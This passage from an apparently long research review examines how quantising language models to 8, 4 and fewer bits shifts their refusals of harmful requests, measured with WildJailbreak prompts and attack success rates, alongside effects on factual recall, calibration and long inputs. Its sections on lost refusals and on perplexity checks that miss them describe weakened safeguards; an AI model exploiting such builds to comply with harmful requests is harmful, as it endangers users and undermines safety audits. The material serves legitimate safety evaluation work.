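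That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from +6.0 to +33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, but these account for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 pairs that Kaya sampled from the remaining 461. One pair in that sample can represent almost 16 prompts, so changing one label can move the estimate by nearly 3 points.

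Kaya and the judge also applied different standards of harm. The software cut replies off at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal and had only started to comply when they were cut off. Kaya counted such a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to help, but the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The shift was in the same direction under both methods. Raising the limit to 384 tokens for 150 of the prompts did not remove the Qwen shift and left the Llama shift unchanged.

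Quantisation had the opposite effect on Llama-3.2-3B, which fulfilled 34.8% of the WildJailbreak requests at 4 bits, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed. The increase on the similarly styled requests was measured on 210 prompts, and Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance.

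A small study can easily overstate an effect. In an earlier round with 200 other WildJailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original (p = 0.0002). On the 400 new prompts, the shift shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The Llama shift also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained significant.

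### The size of the error or its pattern?

Random noise could in principle explain the Qwen2.5-3B result, because the 16-bit model gave 461 harmless replies and only 101 harmful ones, so there were more harmless replies to change. At 4 bits, 68 of the harmless replies became harmful (15%) and 33 of the harmful ones became harmless (33%). To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect, Kaya built copies of the models with artificial rounding errors.

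Let W stand for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the 4-bit weights minus the original ones. Kaya made all of the following copies at 16 bits:

- W + E, which should behave like the real 4-bit build
- W − E, the mirror image, in which every error has the opposite sign
- three copies with the errors shuffled among the weights of each group
- three copies with random Gaussian errors, scaled so that each row of weights moved as far as in the real build
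- W + ½E and W + 2E, with half and twice the real error

A made-up example with four weights shows why the pattern of rounding errors might matter. Suppose rounding changes the weights by +0.04, −0.01, +0.03 and −0.02, and the decision margin moves by 5, −5, 5 and −5 times the respective changes. The margin then rises by 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5. Reversing the sign of every error lowers it by 0.5 instead. Reordering the original errors as +0.04, +0.03, −0.01 and −0.02 raises it by only 0.1, although the errors are as large as before.

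The real models behaved much like this. The table gives the shift in harmful compliance for each copy, in percentage points.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, model opens the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
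| W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The mirrored copies shifted in the opposite direction from the real build, and the six shuffled and Gaussian copies averaged shifts close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). If only the size of the error mattered, all these copies would have shifted about as far as the real build and in the same direction. The shift also grew steadily from W − E to W + 2E.

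The evidence for Llama is less clear-cut than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift would keep its direction if the errors changed sign. Neither mirror image on its own differed significantly from the 16-bit model, though each clearly differed from the real build.

The controls show that one disturbance of this size can move a 3-billion-weight model by several points in either direction, and an audit that tests one build per method samples that range only once. They do not prove that rounding is worse than random noise. The real build shifted further than all six random copies in both models, but if rounding error were equivalent to a random draw, it would still shift furthest about one time in seven. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared.

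The half-size error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant while raising perplexity on ordinary replies by only about 0.5%. This is the most worrying case for anyone who checks a build by its perplexity. Although the model became more cautious here, a loss of refusals could in principle raise perplexity just as little and go unnoticed.

Other ways of storing the weights also changed the result. The next table shows perplexity on the 16-bit model's own replies to harmless prompts, and the change in compliance, in percentage points, in the same settings as before. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format.

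| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen perplexity | Qwen compliance | Llama perplexity | Llama compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +8% | +4.8 | +3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | – | +4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | −16.0 |

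MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen's perplexity but did not make it more compliant. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's overall compliance, although it flipped 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Its extra bits don't explain Qwen's result, because a round-to-nearest build that also used 5 bits per weight changed Qwen's compliance by +4.1 points. Three of the five 4-bit methods made Llama less compliant and none made it significantly more so, so Llama itself may have some tendency to become less compliant when quantised.

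These results come from three small models with greedy decoding. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled replies only in the setting with supplied openings, so the evidence for the Llama shift depends on automatic judges. The main judge was also a 4-bit model, from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

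### Do decision margins shrink?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As Kaya and Khan and Tiwari describe it, they studied 16 language models and found that quantisation shrinks decision margins roughly linearly instead of adding random noise. If m is the margin before quantisation and m' the margin after it,

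m' ≈ c·m + b

where c is usually below 1 and b is an offset. Multiplying every margin by 0.8 has exactly the same effect on a choice between two options as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25. It makes sampled replies less predictable but cannot change a greedy reply, because a positive margin stays positive. Under greedy decoding, flips have to come from the offset or from scatter around the line. The next table shows what happens to three refusal margins, with c = 0.8 and three different offsets. The model refuses if the margin is positive.

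| Original margin | b = 0 | b = −0.6 | b = +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The negative offset turns the narrow refusal into compliance, while the positive one turns the narrow compliance into a refusal. Two builds of one model could therefore shrink its margins equally but shift its refusal rate in opposite directions.

*HiFA4* (2026) reports evidence for shrinkage. Quantising the attention calculation directly to 4 bits narrowed the gap between the two highest logits on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, even for questions that the model answered correctly both before and after quantisation. But noise could also narrow this gap when a question has several options, because the runner-up is whichever wrong option has the highest logit, and noise will often raise the logit of at least one wrong option.

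When Khan and Tiwari fitted the formula to Laya, they found almost no shrinkage. Their results for different precisions were as follows.

| Bits | c | b | Scatter (standard deviation) | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

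The slope c stays close to 1, while the scatter roughly doubles with each of the last two reductions in precision. The negative offset may partly be the runner-up effect again, since Khan and Tiwari measured the margin against the best of the other options. This result shows that rounding does not always cause shrinkage, but it does not refute a pattern found in 16 language models, because Laya has only 421 million weights and does not write text.

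The largest test of the idea that quantisation only adds random noise used reward models, which score replies so that software can pick the better one. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantised eight reward models to 4 bits and compared their choices before and after on the 2,985 pairs of replies in the RewardBench benchmark. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of each model's choices flipped. In one Llama-based model with a billion weights, 119 choices changed, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

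They assume that rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each margin m. The probability of a flip is then Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin equal to σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 3σ flips 0.1% of the time. In the models they tested, 89% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The share of all choices with margins below 2σ fell from 25% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7% in one with 8 billion, which would explain why small models flip more often.

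The formula overestimated the number of flips in reward models, typically by 20% to 45%, but underestimated it in two of six tests of chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, and 37.6% did. Shewale and colleagues also found that margins shrank under some quantisation methods, but accounting for this did not improve their predictions of which choices would flip.

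Noise does explain what happens when a model's top choices are nearly tied. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two language models that fill in many positions of a text at once. Quantisation changed 47% of the tokens chosen with a margin below 0.1 in one model and 51% in the other, about what a coin toss would give. Shrinkage alone would have changed none. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, by Hua, Lotfi and Chen, likewise reports that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

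The same formula suggests why plain refusals can survive at 4 bits and then fail suddenly at lower precision. *QuantiBias* (2026) points out that the noise roughly doubles with every bit removed. If its standard deviation is 1 at 4 bits, a refusal with a margin of 6 has about a one in a billion chance of flipping. At 3 bits the chance is 0.1%, and at 2 bits it is 7%. In the models it tested, refusals of overtly harmful requests held up at low precision while bias in open-ended replies grew worse. The explanation doesn't fit Kadadekar's 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost most of their refusals of plain requests, unless that model's margins were already small.

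### Can both accounts be right?

Razan and Shivam presented a theory at a NeurIPS workshop in 2026 that suggests how the accounts might fit together. Like the four-weight example, it uses a first-order approximation, which multiplies each weight's error by the margin's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results. It therefore predicts that reversing the error reverses the change in the margin, and that halving the error halves the change. The results from Kaya's mirrored and scaled copies were fairly close to these predictions.

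Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam compared real 4-bit error with random weight noise, looking at the margin for the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as every margin-based account predicts. But there were more flips than random noise could explain, and Shewale and colleagues found the same in some of their chat-model judges. Real rounding error may line up with the weights that matter most for the decision, whereas noise spread evenly in all directions would not.

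Kaya's findings and those of Wu and colleagues therefore need not conflict. In a given build, the rounding error changes each prompt's margin by an amount fixed for that prompt. If the new margins are plotted against the old ones for many prompts, Wu and colleagues' formula is a line through the points. A different rounding error would give different points, perhaps with an offset of the opposite sign. The formula describes how margins change within one build, and Kaya's controls address why the offset differs between builds.

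The two accounts would conflict over whether some shrinkage occurs in every build, whatever its rounding error. Kaya recorded labels, not margins, so we can't tell from the published shifts. An experimenter could use the same copies to measure the refusal margins of W + E and W − E directly. If c is below 1 in both and b changes sign between them, both accounts are correct. If c is above 1 in one of them, the shrinkage also depends on the particular error.

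### What internal probes show

Researchers have not yet been able to explain which quantised builds lose refusals by taking measurements inside the models. Most of these measurements rely on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Moving the activity along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

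Kadadekar compared this direction before and after quantisation in the audit's 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.97 in every build, even in those that had lost more than half their refusals. The measurement used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, at a layer about 65% of the way through each model, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), a self-published account of the same experiments.

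Quantisation can reduce refusals even if it leaves the refusal direction unchanged. The direction is the average activity for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. If rounding shifts the activity for every prompt by the same amount, the shift cancels out in the subtraction, but it may still move every prompt closer to compliance. The cosine also doesn't measure damage in later layers.

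Kaya avoided the first problem by measuring how far each prompt's activity moved along the original direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build moved activity towards compliance and the mirror image moved it slightly towards refusal, as expected. But MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian copies moved activity almost as far towards compliance as the 4-bit build did, without making the model more compliant. The 4-bit build also moved activity further in the setting where the build's behaviour had not changed. Across 15 builds, the correlation between this movement and compliance was −0.44 and not significant. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was −0.54 across 14 builds and barely significant.

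Kadadekar's other probes did no better. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by more than 60 points in both its AWQ and GPTQ builds, yet its uncertainty about the first token rose slightly in one and fell sharply in the other. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much error as the rest, but this was true in builds of every kind. These neurons may simply be more active, which would make larger absolute errors unsurprising.

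These probes failed to pick out dangerous builds, but this is weak evidence because Banterhearts compared nine builds labelled dangerous with only two labelled neutral. Those two, the Qwen2.5-1.5B builds, had lost both quality and safety, so the comparison group contained no build with intact refusals.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou had more success with a quantised KV cache in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, which covers eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Refusals collapsed or survived depending on whether the channels that carry them overlapped with those containing unusually large values. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Rounding the cache differs from rounding the weights, but in both cases the location of the error can matter more than its overall size.

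## Does quantisation make a model less accurate?

At 8 bits, quantised models usually answer about as accurately as the originals. At 4 bits, most lose between one and six percentage points on questions answered from memory, and some lose far more on long inputs. Accuracy falls steeply between 3 and 2 bits. Many individual answers also change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but these changes partly cancel out in the averages.

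### What a wrong answer can mean

Rounding can make a model lose a fact, become less confident in a fact it still recalls, or answer more often when it should say that it doesn't know. Suppose a 16-bit model is asked for the name of someone's mother and gives the right name a probability of 70%, a wrong name 20% and "I don't know" 10%. If a 4-bit version changes these to 45%, 40% and 15%, greedy decoding still produces the right name, so an accuracy test at T = 0 shows no loss. At T = 1, the model's chance of giving the right name falls from 70% to 45%.

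If the build instead gives the right name a probability of 40% and the wrong one 45%, the same test counts the fact as lost, although the right name is still a close second. The table shows what the common tests can detect.

| Test | Lost facts | Lower confidence | Readiness to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions from memory, greedy decoding | yes | no | no |
| The same questions, with probabilities recorded | yes | yes | no |
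| Trap questions that have no answer | no | no | yes |
| Long answers, with "I don't know" counted separately | partly | no | yes |

Most published scores come from tests of the kind in the first row.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that quantisation can change a model's individual answers while barely changing its average score. They compared quantised Llama 2 and Yi models with the 16-bit originals and counted an answer as a flip if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, an AWQ-quantised Llama-2-13B scored only 0.15 points below the original's 53.54%, but 6.36% of its answers flipped. If the test used all 14,042 questions in the standard set, about 457 answers became wrong and 436 became right.

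Quantisation corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, even though only one of the options a wrong answer can change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two leading options. In Llama-2-13B, this gap averaged 0.72 when the model was right and 0.44 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. The AWQ version changed about 6% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. About 46% of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected from a random choice among the other three options, presumably because the right option was often the runner-up.

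Newer results show that the two directions do not always cancel out. *HiFA4* gives counts for three models on the same 14,042 questions, although it rounds the attention calculation to 4 bits and leaves the weights unchanged. The first row of the table is the estimate for Llama-2-13B.

| Model and what was rounded | Became wrong | Became right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, weights (AWQ) | 457 | 436 | −0.15 |
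| Mistral-7B, attention | 696 | 642 | −0.38 |
| Phi-4B, attention | 943 | 558 | −2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention | 976 | 514 | −3.29 |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar numbers of flips, 1,338 and 1,490, but Llama lost almost nine times as much accuracy. Another 619 of Mistral's answers changed from one wrong option to another, which affects neither the flip count nor the accuracy.

Quantisation methods that use the same number of bits can flip very different shares of answers. In Dutta and colleagues' tests on MMLU, 8-bit GPTQ, which rounds only the weights, flipped at most 1.4% of answers in any model. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that also rounds the signals between layers, flipped 13.6% in Llama-2-7B.

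It is less clear whether flips on an exam predict worse replies in conversation. GPT-4 graded the models' replies to 80 two-part prompts on a ten-point scale. Llama-2-70B fell from 7.43 at 16 bits to 6.94 with AWQ and 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ. But the 8-bit GPTQ version, which had flipped only 0.26% of the exam answers, also lost 0.2 points, and one 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B gained 0.3. Differences of that size may be noise in the grading.

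### Facts recalled from memory

Multiple-choice exams let a model recognise an answer without having to recall it. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested recall directly with 9,696 prompts about facts such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. The table shows the percentage that each build completed correctly. Bitsandbytes is the software that provides NF4 and LLM.int8(), but the paper does not specify which bitsandbytes 4-bit variant it used.

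| Model | 16-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25 | 63.01 | 60.72 | 60.60 | 60.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08 | 73.06 | 70.33 | 70.61 | 25.20 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.62 | 76.95 | 72.19 | 71.83 | – |

The 8-bit builds lost less than a point. The 4-bit builds lost 2.5 to 5.8 points, apart from one that collapsed. The results label a GPTQ build of Llama3-8B, which scored 71.39%, as 8-bit, but the paper's model list includes only a 4-bit one. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but these figures barely support that. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B lost nearly the same amount with AWQ and with bitsandbytes, and the 14B model had the largest loss.

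Forgotten facts probably don't fully explain that drop from 73% to 25%. On a second set of questions, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B stayed close to the original. It scored 32% on one type of single-fact question and 45% on another, while the original scored 35% and 40%. Perhaps the first test's prompts, or a fault in that run, kept the model from producing facts it still stored. On the first type of question in the second set, Llama3-8B's score rose unexpectedly, from 7.8% at 16 bits to 22.4% with AWQ. Rounding cannot add facts to a model, so some of these scores must depend on how the model words or formats its answers.

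Quantisation tends to reduce accuracy most on facts that a model already recalls unreliably. At 4 bits with bitsandbytes, Qwen2.5-7B still named every capital city correctly, but its score fell from 49% to 39% on chief executives and from 39% to 32% on people's mothers. This would happen if the model scored the right answers only slightly above the wrong ones, so that small changes to its weights could reverse the order. Exceptions include the evolution of Pokémon characters, where its score fell from 100% to 89%.

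Larger models may lose less accuracy when quantised. Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B scored 82.2% at 16 bits, 81.9% at 8 bits and 81.0% at 4 bits on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. But TriviaQA was easy for this model, so the small loss may be due as much to the questions as to the model's size.

Quantisation also seems to harm recall more than reading. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) mainly rounds the signals between layers, which does more damage than rounding weights to the same precision. In one setting, Qwen3-4B lost 32% of its accuracy on questions from memory but only 4% on finding facts in a supplied text. In three other models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 10% to 17%. Perplexity still ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings correctly for questions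 from memory, so it can help in choosing between builds even though it understates the loss.

### Between 3 and 2 bits

*Any-Rate* (2026) shows that accuracy drops steeply at very low precision. It tests methods for storing one copy of a model that can run at several precisions. With three existing methods, Qwen2.5-3B answered 32% to 37% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at 3 bits, but only 0.2%, 7.8% and 14.1% at 2 bits. With the paper's own method, it answered 30.8% correctly at 2.5 bits and 18.0% at 2 bits, so most of the loss with that method came between 2.5 and 2 bits.

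Multiple-choice scores show much less of this decline. The method whose score fell from 36.5% to 14.1% on TriviaQA dropped only from 76.8% to 69.4% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. PIQA has two options per question, so guessing alone scores 50%.

These figures come from one small model and from quantisation methods that must work at several precisions at once. A larger model, or a method designed only for 2 bits, might lose less accuracy. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using six quantisation methods at 2 to 8 bits. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose with the total number of bits, which is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. For example, a model with 16 billion weights at 4 bits has the same total as one with 4 billion weights at 16 bits.

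### Confidence

A model's confidence is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ayadi and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the choice spreads:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

They averaged this over the answer and calculated an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy kept rising with total bits, but the AUROC peaked for medium-sized models at 4 bits. Some 4-bit builds of Llama-3-8B also had a higher AUROC than the original when the questions contained typing errors, slang or emoji, and were about as accurate.

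Rounding can raise a model's AUROC without improving its judgement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with high confidence, 20 right with low confidence, and 20 wrong with low confidence. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.875. If rounding then turns ten of the low-confidence right answers into wrong ones, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but the AUROC rises to 0.93 because low confidence has become a better sign of error. Losing facts the model was unsure of could therefore produce at least part of the peak.

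The AUROC also depends only on the order of the answers, so it would not change if a model became too sure of every answer by the same degree. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, needs a different measure. Ayadi and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. A lower score is better, and confident errors raise it the most. With two possible tokens, a model that gives 80% to the right token scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while a model that gives 80% to the wrong token scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

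### Declining to answer and inventing one

Quantisation does not always make a model more likely to guess. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families by having them write biographies of 100 people and scoring how many of the claims were true. The 8-bit versions matched the originals. The 4-bit versions lost 1.3 to 2.1 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant only for NF4.

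Most of that drop came from replies with no checkable claims, which scored zero. Llama-3.1-70B gave such replies 29% of the time at 16 bits, 30% at 8 bits and 52% with NF4. A user would notice that the model answered much less often, but someone who saw only the average score might think it had forgotten facts or invented more of them.

*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invent the names of software packages when they write installation commands. For a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the rate was 40.6% at full precision and 43.0% at 8 bits, and the paper reports a far larger rise at 4 bits. It attributes the rise to lost knowledge. But a model that has forgotten the right package could say so instead of inventing one, so the rate reflects both poorer recall and a willingness to guess.

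Trap questions measure that willingness directly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* includes one suitable pair, Qwen3 235B and a copy in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The table gives each version's percentages at the temperature and on the hardware where it was most accurate overall.

| Input length | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FP8 | Fabrication, original | Fabrication, FP8 |
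|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 90.20 | 88.51 | 20.24 | 23.61 |
| 128K | 79.90 | 79.79 | 22.08 | 23.54 |
| 200K | 69.93 | 69.52 | 35.68 | 34.66 |

The FP8 copy fabricated 3.4 percentage points more often at 32K and 1.0 point less often at 200K. Two identical servers running the original at 32K differed by 2.4 points, so only the 32K gap is larger than the known variation between runs, and only slightly. If the test had 126 trap questions at that length, as its percentages suggest, the 3.4-point gap is about four questions.

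Under greedy decoding at 32K, the FP8 copy fabricated more than the original, by 2.4 points on Nvidia hardware and 4.1 points on AMD. Both tests used the same questions, so neither result independently confirms the other. At 128K, the two versions fabricate at nearly the same rate when each runs at the temperature where it fabricates least (22.08% for the original and 21.81% for FP8). FP8 may slightly increase fabrication at 32K, but there is no sign that it makes long documents riskier.

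### Long inputs

At 4 bits, by contrast, the loss tends to grow with the length of the input. Mekala and colleagues had the same five models search for hidden facts in texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, in English and 25 other languages, and judge claims about whole novels. All models used greedy decoding. Across all the tasks, including the biographies and a story-writing test, the models lost an average of less than one point with the two 8-bit methods, 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with 4-bit GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. In the search tasks, the losses increased with length, and at 128,000 tokens the worst 4-bit average was 23 points below the original.

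The models behind that average differed widely. With NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on the multilingual search task at the two longer lengths, whereas Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6. Testing only the Qwen model would have suggested that NF4 was harmless. The loss also depended on language. The 4-bit methods lost 2.1 to 4.6 points on this task in English, but NF4 lost 14 points in other widely used languages.

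The multilingual task also includes texts with no hidden fact, where the right answer is that there is none. With the same method, Llama-3.1-70B had become much more likely to withhold claims in its biographies, so part of its 59-point loss may come from answering that there was no hidden fact when there was one, but it is impossible to tell how much from the combined score. The losses were smaller on the novels, but the 16-bit models had little accuracy to lose there, since they scored only about 30% and guessing scores 25%.

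Mekala and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors in how models encode token positions build up over long texts, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that a longer text contains more near matches. These would narrow the margin between the right fact and similar but wrong ones, so the same rounding error would change more answers.

There is some evidence that quantisation error can grow with context length. When *HiFA4* rounded Qwen3-8B's attention calculation to 4 bits without any correction, the error in the attention output rose from 51.5% at 4,000 tokens to 63.1% at 40,000. The model still found every hidden fact at each length, so the test did not detect the growing error. A correction designed for that model kept the error at about 12% throughout, which suggests that the growth depends on the quantisation method and is not inevitable at 4 bits.

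## Do the settings weaken refusals more in combination?

Only one experiment seems to have measured safety while varying both quantisation and temperature, and neither setting consistently made the other's effect worse. Quantising the KV cache can make some models refuse much less often, but in a small test with up to 8,192 tokens of added text, this drop in refusals did not grow with context length. No published experiment seems to have measured refusals while varying temperature, context length and precision together.

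### What an interaction is

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a 16-bit model refuses 90% of harmful requests under greedy decoding (T = 0). Quantising it to 4 bits lowers the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, and raising the temperature to 1 instead lowers it by 4. If the effects add up, changing both settings lowers the rate by 7 points. If changing both lowers it by 15, the interaction is 15 − (3 + 4) = 8 points.

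| | T = 0 | T = 1, effects add up | T = 1, effects interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 4-bit | 87% | 83% | 75% |

An interaction can also be negative, when the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

Studies that change one setting at a time can't detect this, because they never test the 4-bit model at T = 1, the only case where the two scenarios differ. Kadadekar compared builds with the same decoding settings, and Larsen varied the temperature and the random seed but not the precision. Adding one study's effect to the other's would assume that the two don't interact. The self-published *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from Chimeraforge, makes this assumption. It sorts 24 configurations into risk levels by adding the effect of quantisation to the effect of serving several requests at once, and acknowledges that no experiment has tested whether the two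 are independent.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the settings. Estimating an interaction this way takes a lot of data, because it is calculated from four refusal rates, each with its own sampling error. The 8-point interaction in the example would have a margin of error of about 10 points with 200 separately drawn requests per combination, and about 3 points with 2,000. Using the same requests for all four combinations usually reduces the margin further.

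### What decision margins predict

Decision margins give reasons to expect that one setting could either strengthen or weaken another's effect on refusals. Suppose rounding lowers the margin by one logit for each of two requests. The table shows how many percentage points this takes off the chance of a refusal.

| Original margin | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 24 | 12 |
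| 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

For the request with the narrow margin, rounding reduces refusals less at higher temperatures. Under greedy decoding, rounding makes the model always comply where it had always refused. Sampling cannot lower the refusal rate any further, and at T = 1 the rounded model refuses in 38% of replies. With the wider-margin request, the rounded model still refuses under greedy decoding but does so less often when the software samples.

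In a set with one narrow refusal for every nine wider ones, these effects nearly cancel. Rounding would lower the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at T = 0 and by about 9 at T = 1. A test of average rates would show almost no interaction, even though the effect of rounding on each request depends heavily on the temperature.

The settings might also reinforce each other through the way refusals open. Quantisation and a high temperature can both make openings more varied, so a quantised model at a high temperature might leave its usual opening more often than it would with either change alone. Howard and colleagues found that the refusal feature they tracked was active less often in replies that left the usual opening, but it was still active at least once in about 79% of the sampled replies at every temperature. They did not test quantised models for this.

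### Quantisation and temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, ran a factorial experiment on nine instruction-tuned models from six families, at three precisions (16 bits, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report results for 161 of the 162 combinations of model, precision and temperature, with 2,000 replies per combination and about 322,000 in all. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies. The main outcome was the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful content that succeed.

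Quantising to 4 bits left this rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal describe the damage as concentrated in that model, so the rise in the other remaining model was presumably small.

SmolLM3-3B was also the least safe model before quantisation. This fits the margin account, since a model that often complies probably refuses many requests only narrowly. But one model is weak evidence for a rule, and Kadadekar's AWQ builds don't follow it closely. The experiment changed both the quantisation method and the precision, so it cannot show whether a difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit builds comes from the number of bits or the method.

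Temperature mainly affected consistency. In vulnerable models, DFR, a measure of how often the safety decision changed, reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Two independent replies to the same request disagree at most half the time on average. Because DFR exceeded 50%, it probably compares more than two replies, or compares sampled replies with a greedy one. In Larsen's experiment, many labels also changed while the average changed little, but the numbers were smaller.

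Prasad and Pal measured the interaction with a Compound Degradation Index, which ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. If the index is the joint change minus the sum of the separate changes, the joint change in attack success rate ranged from 19.5 points below that sum to 4.5 points above it in the worst case. They conclude that the two settings do not systematically compound.

The largest positive value may be due to chance. With 2,000 independent replies per combination and an attack success rate of about 20%, an interaction has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, and more if many of the replies answered the same prompts. Nine models, two reduced precisions and five temperatures above zero also give about 90 chances for an unusually high value. But −0.195 is too far from zero to be explained by chance. One would expect a joint effect so much smaller than the sum of the separate effects if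 rounding and sampling could each overturn many of the same narrow refusals.

The experiment did not test temperatures above 1 or precision below 4 bits. At lower precision, quantisation and temperature interact, at least in their effect on accuracy. *TempQuant* (2026), which proposes a way to choose a temperature for a quantised model, compared three temperatures on mathematical problems and other tests. The 16-bit models were about equally accurate at all three, while the accuracy of the 3-bit models depended heavily on the temperature. Much of the accuracy lost with 3-bit GPTQ was due to endless repetition, which greedy decoding also causes in some models on very long inputs. Models stored in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, behaved similarly.

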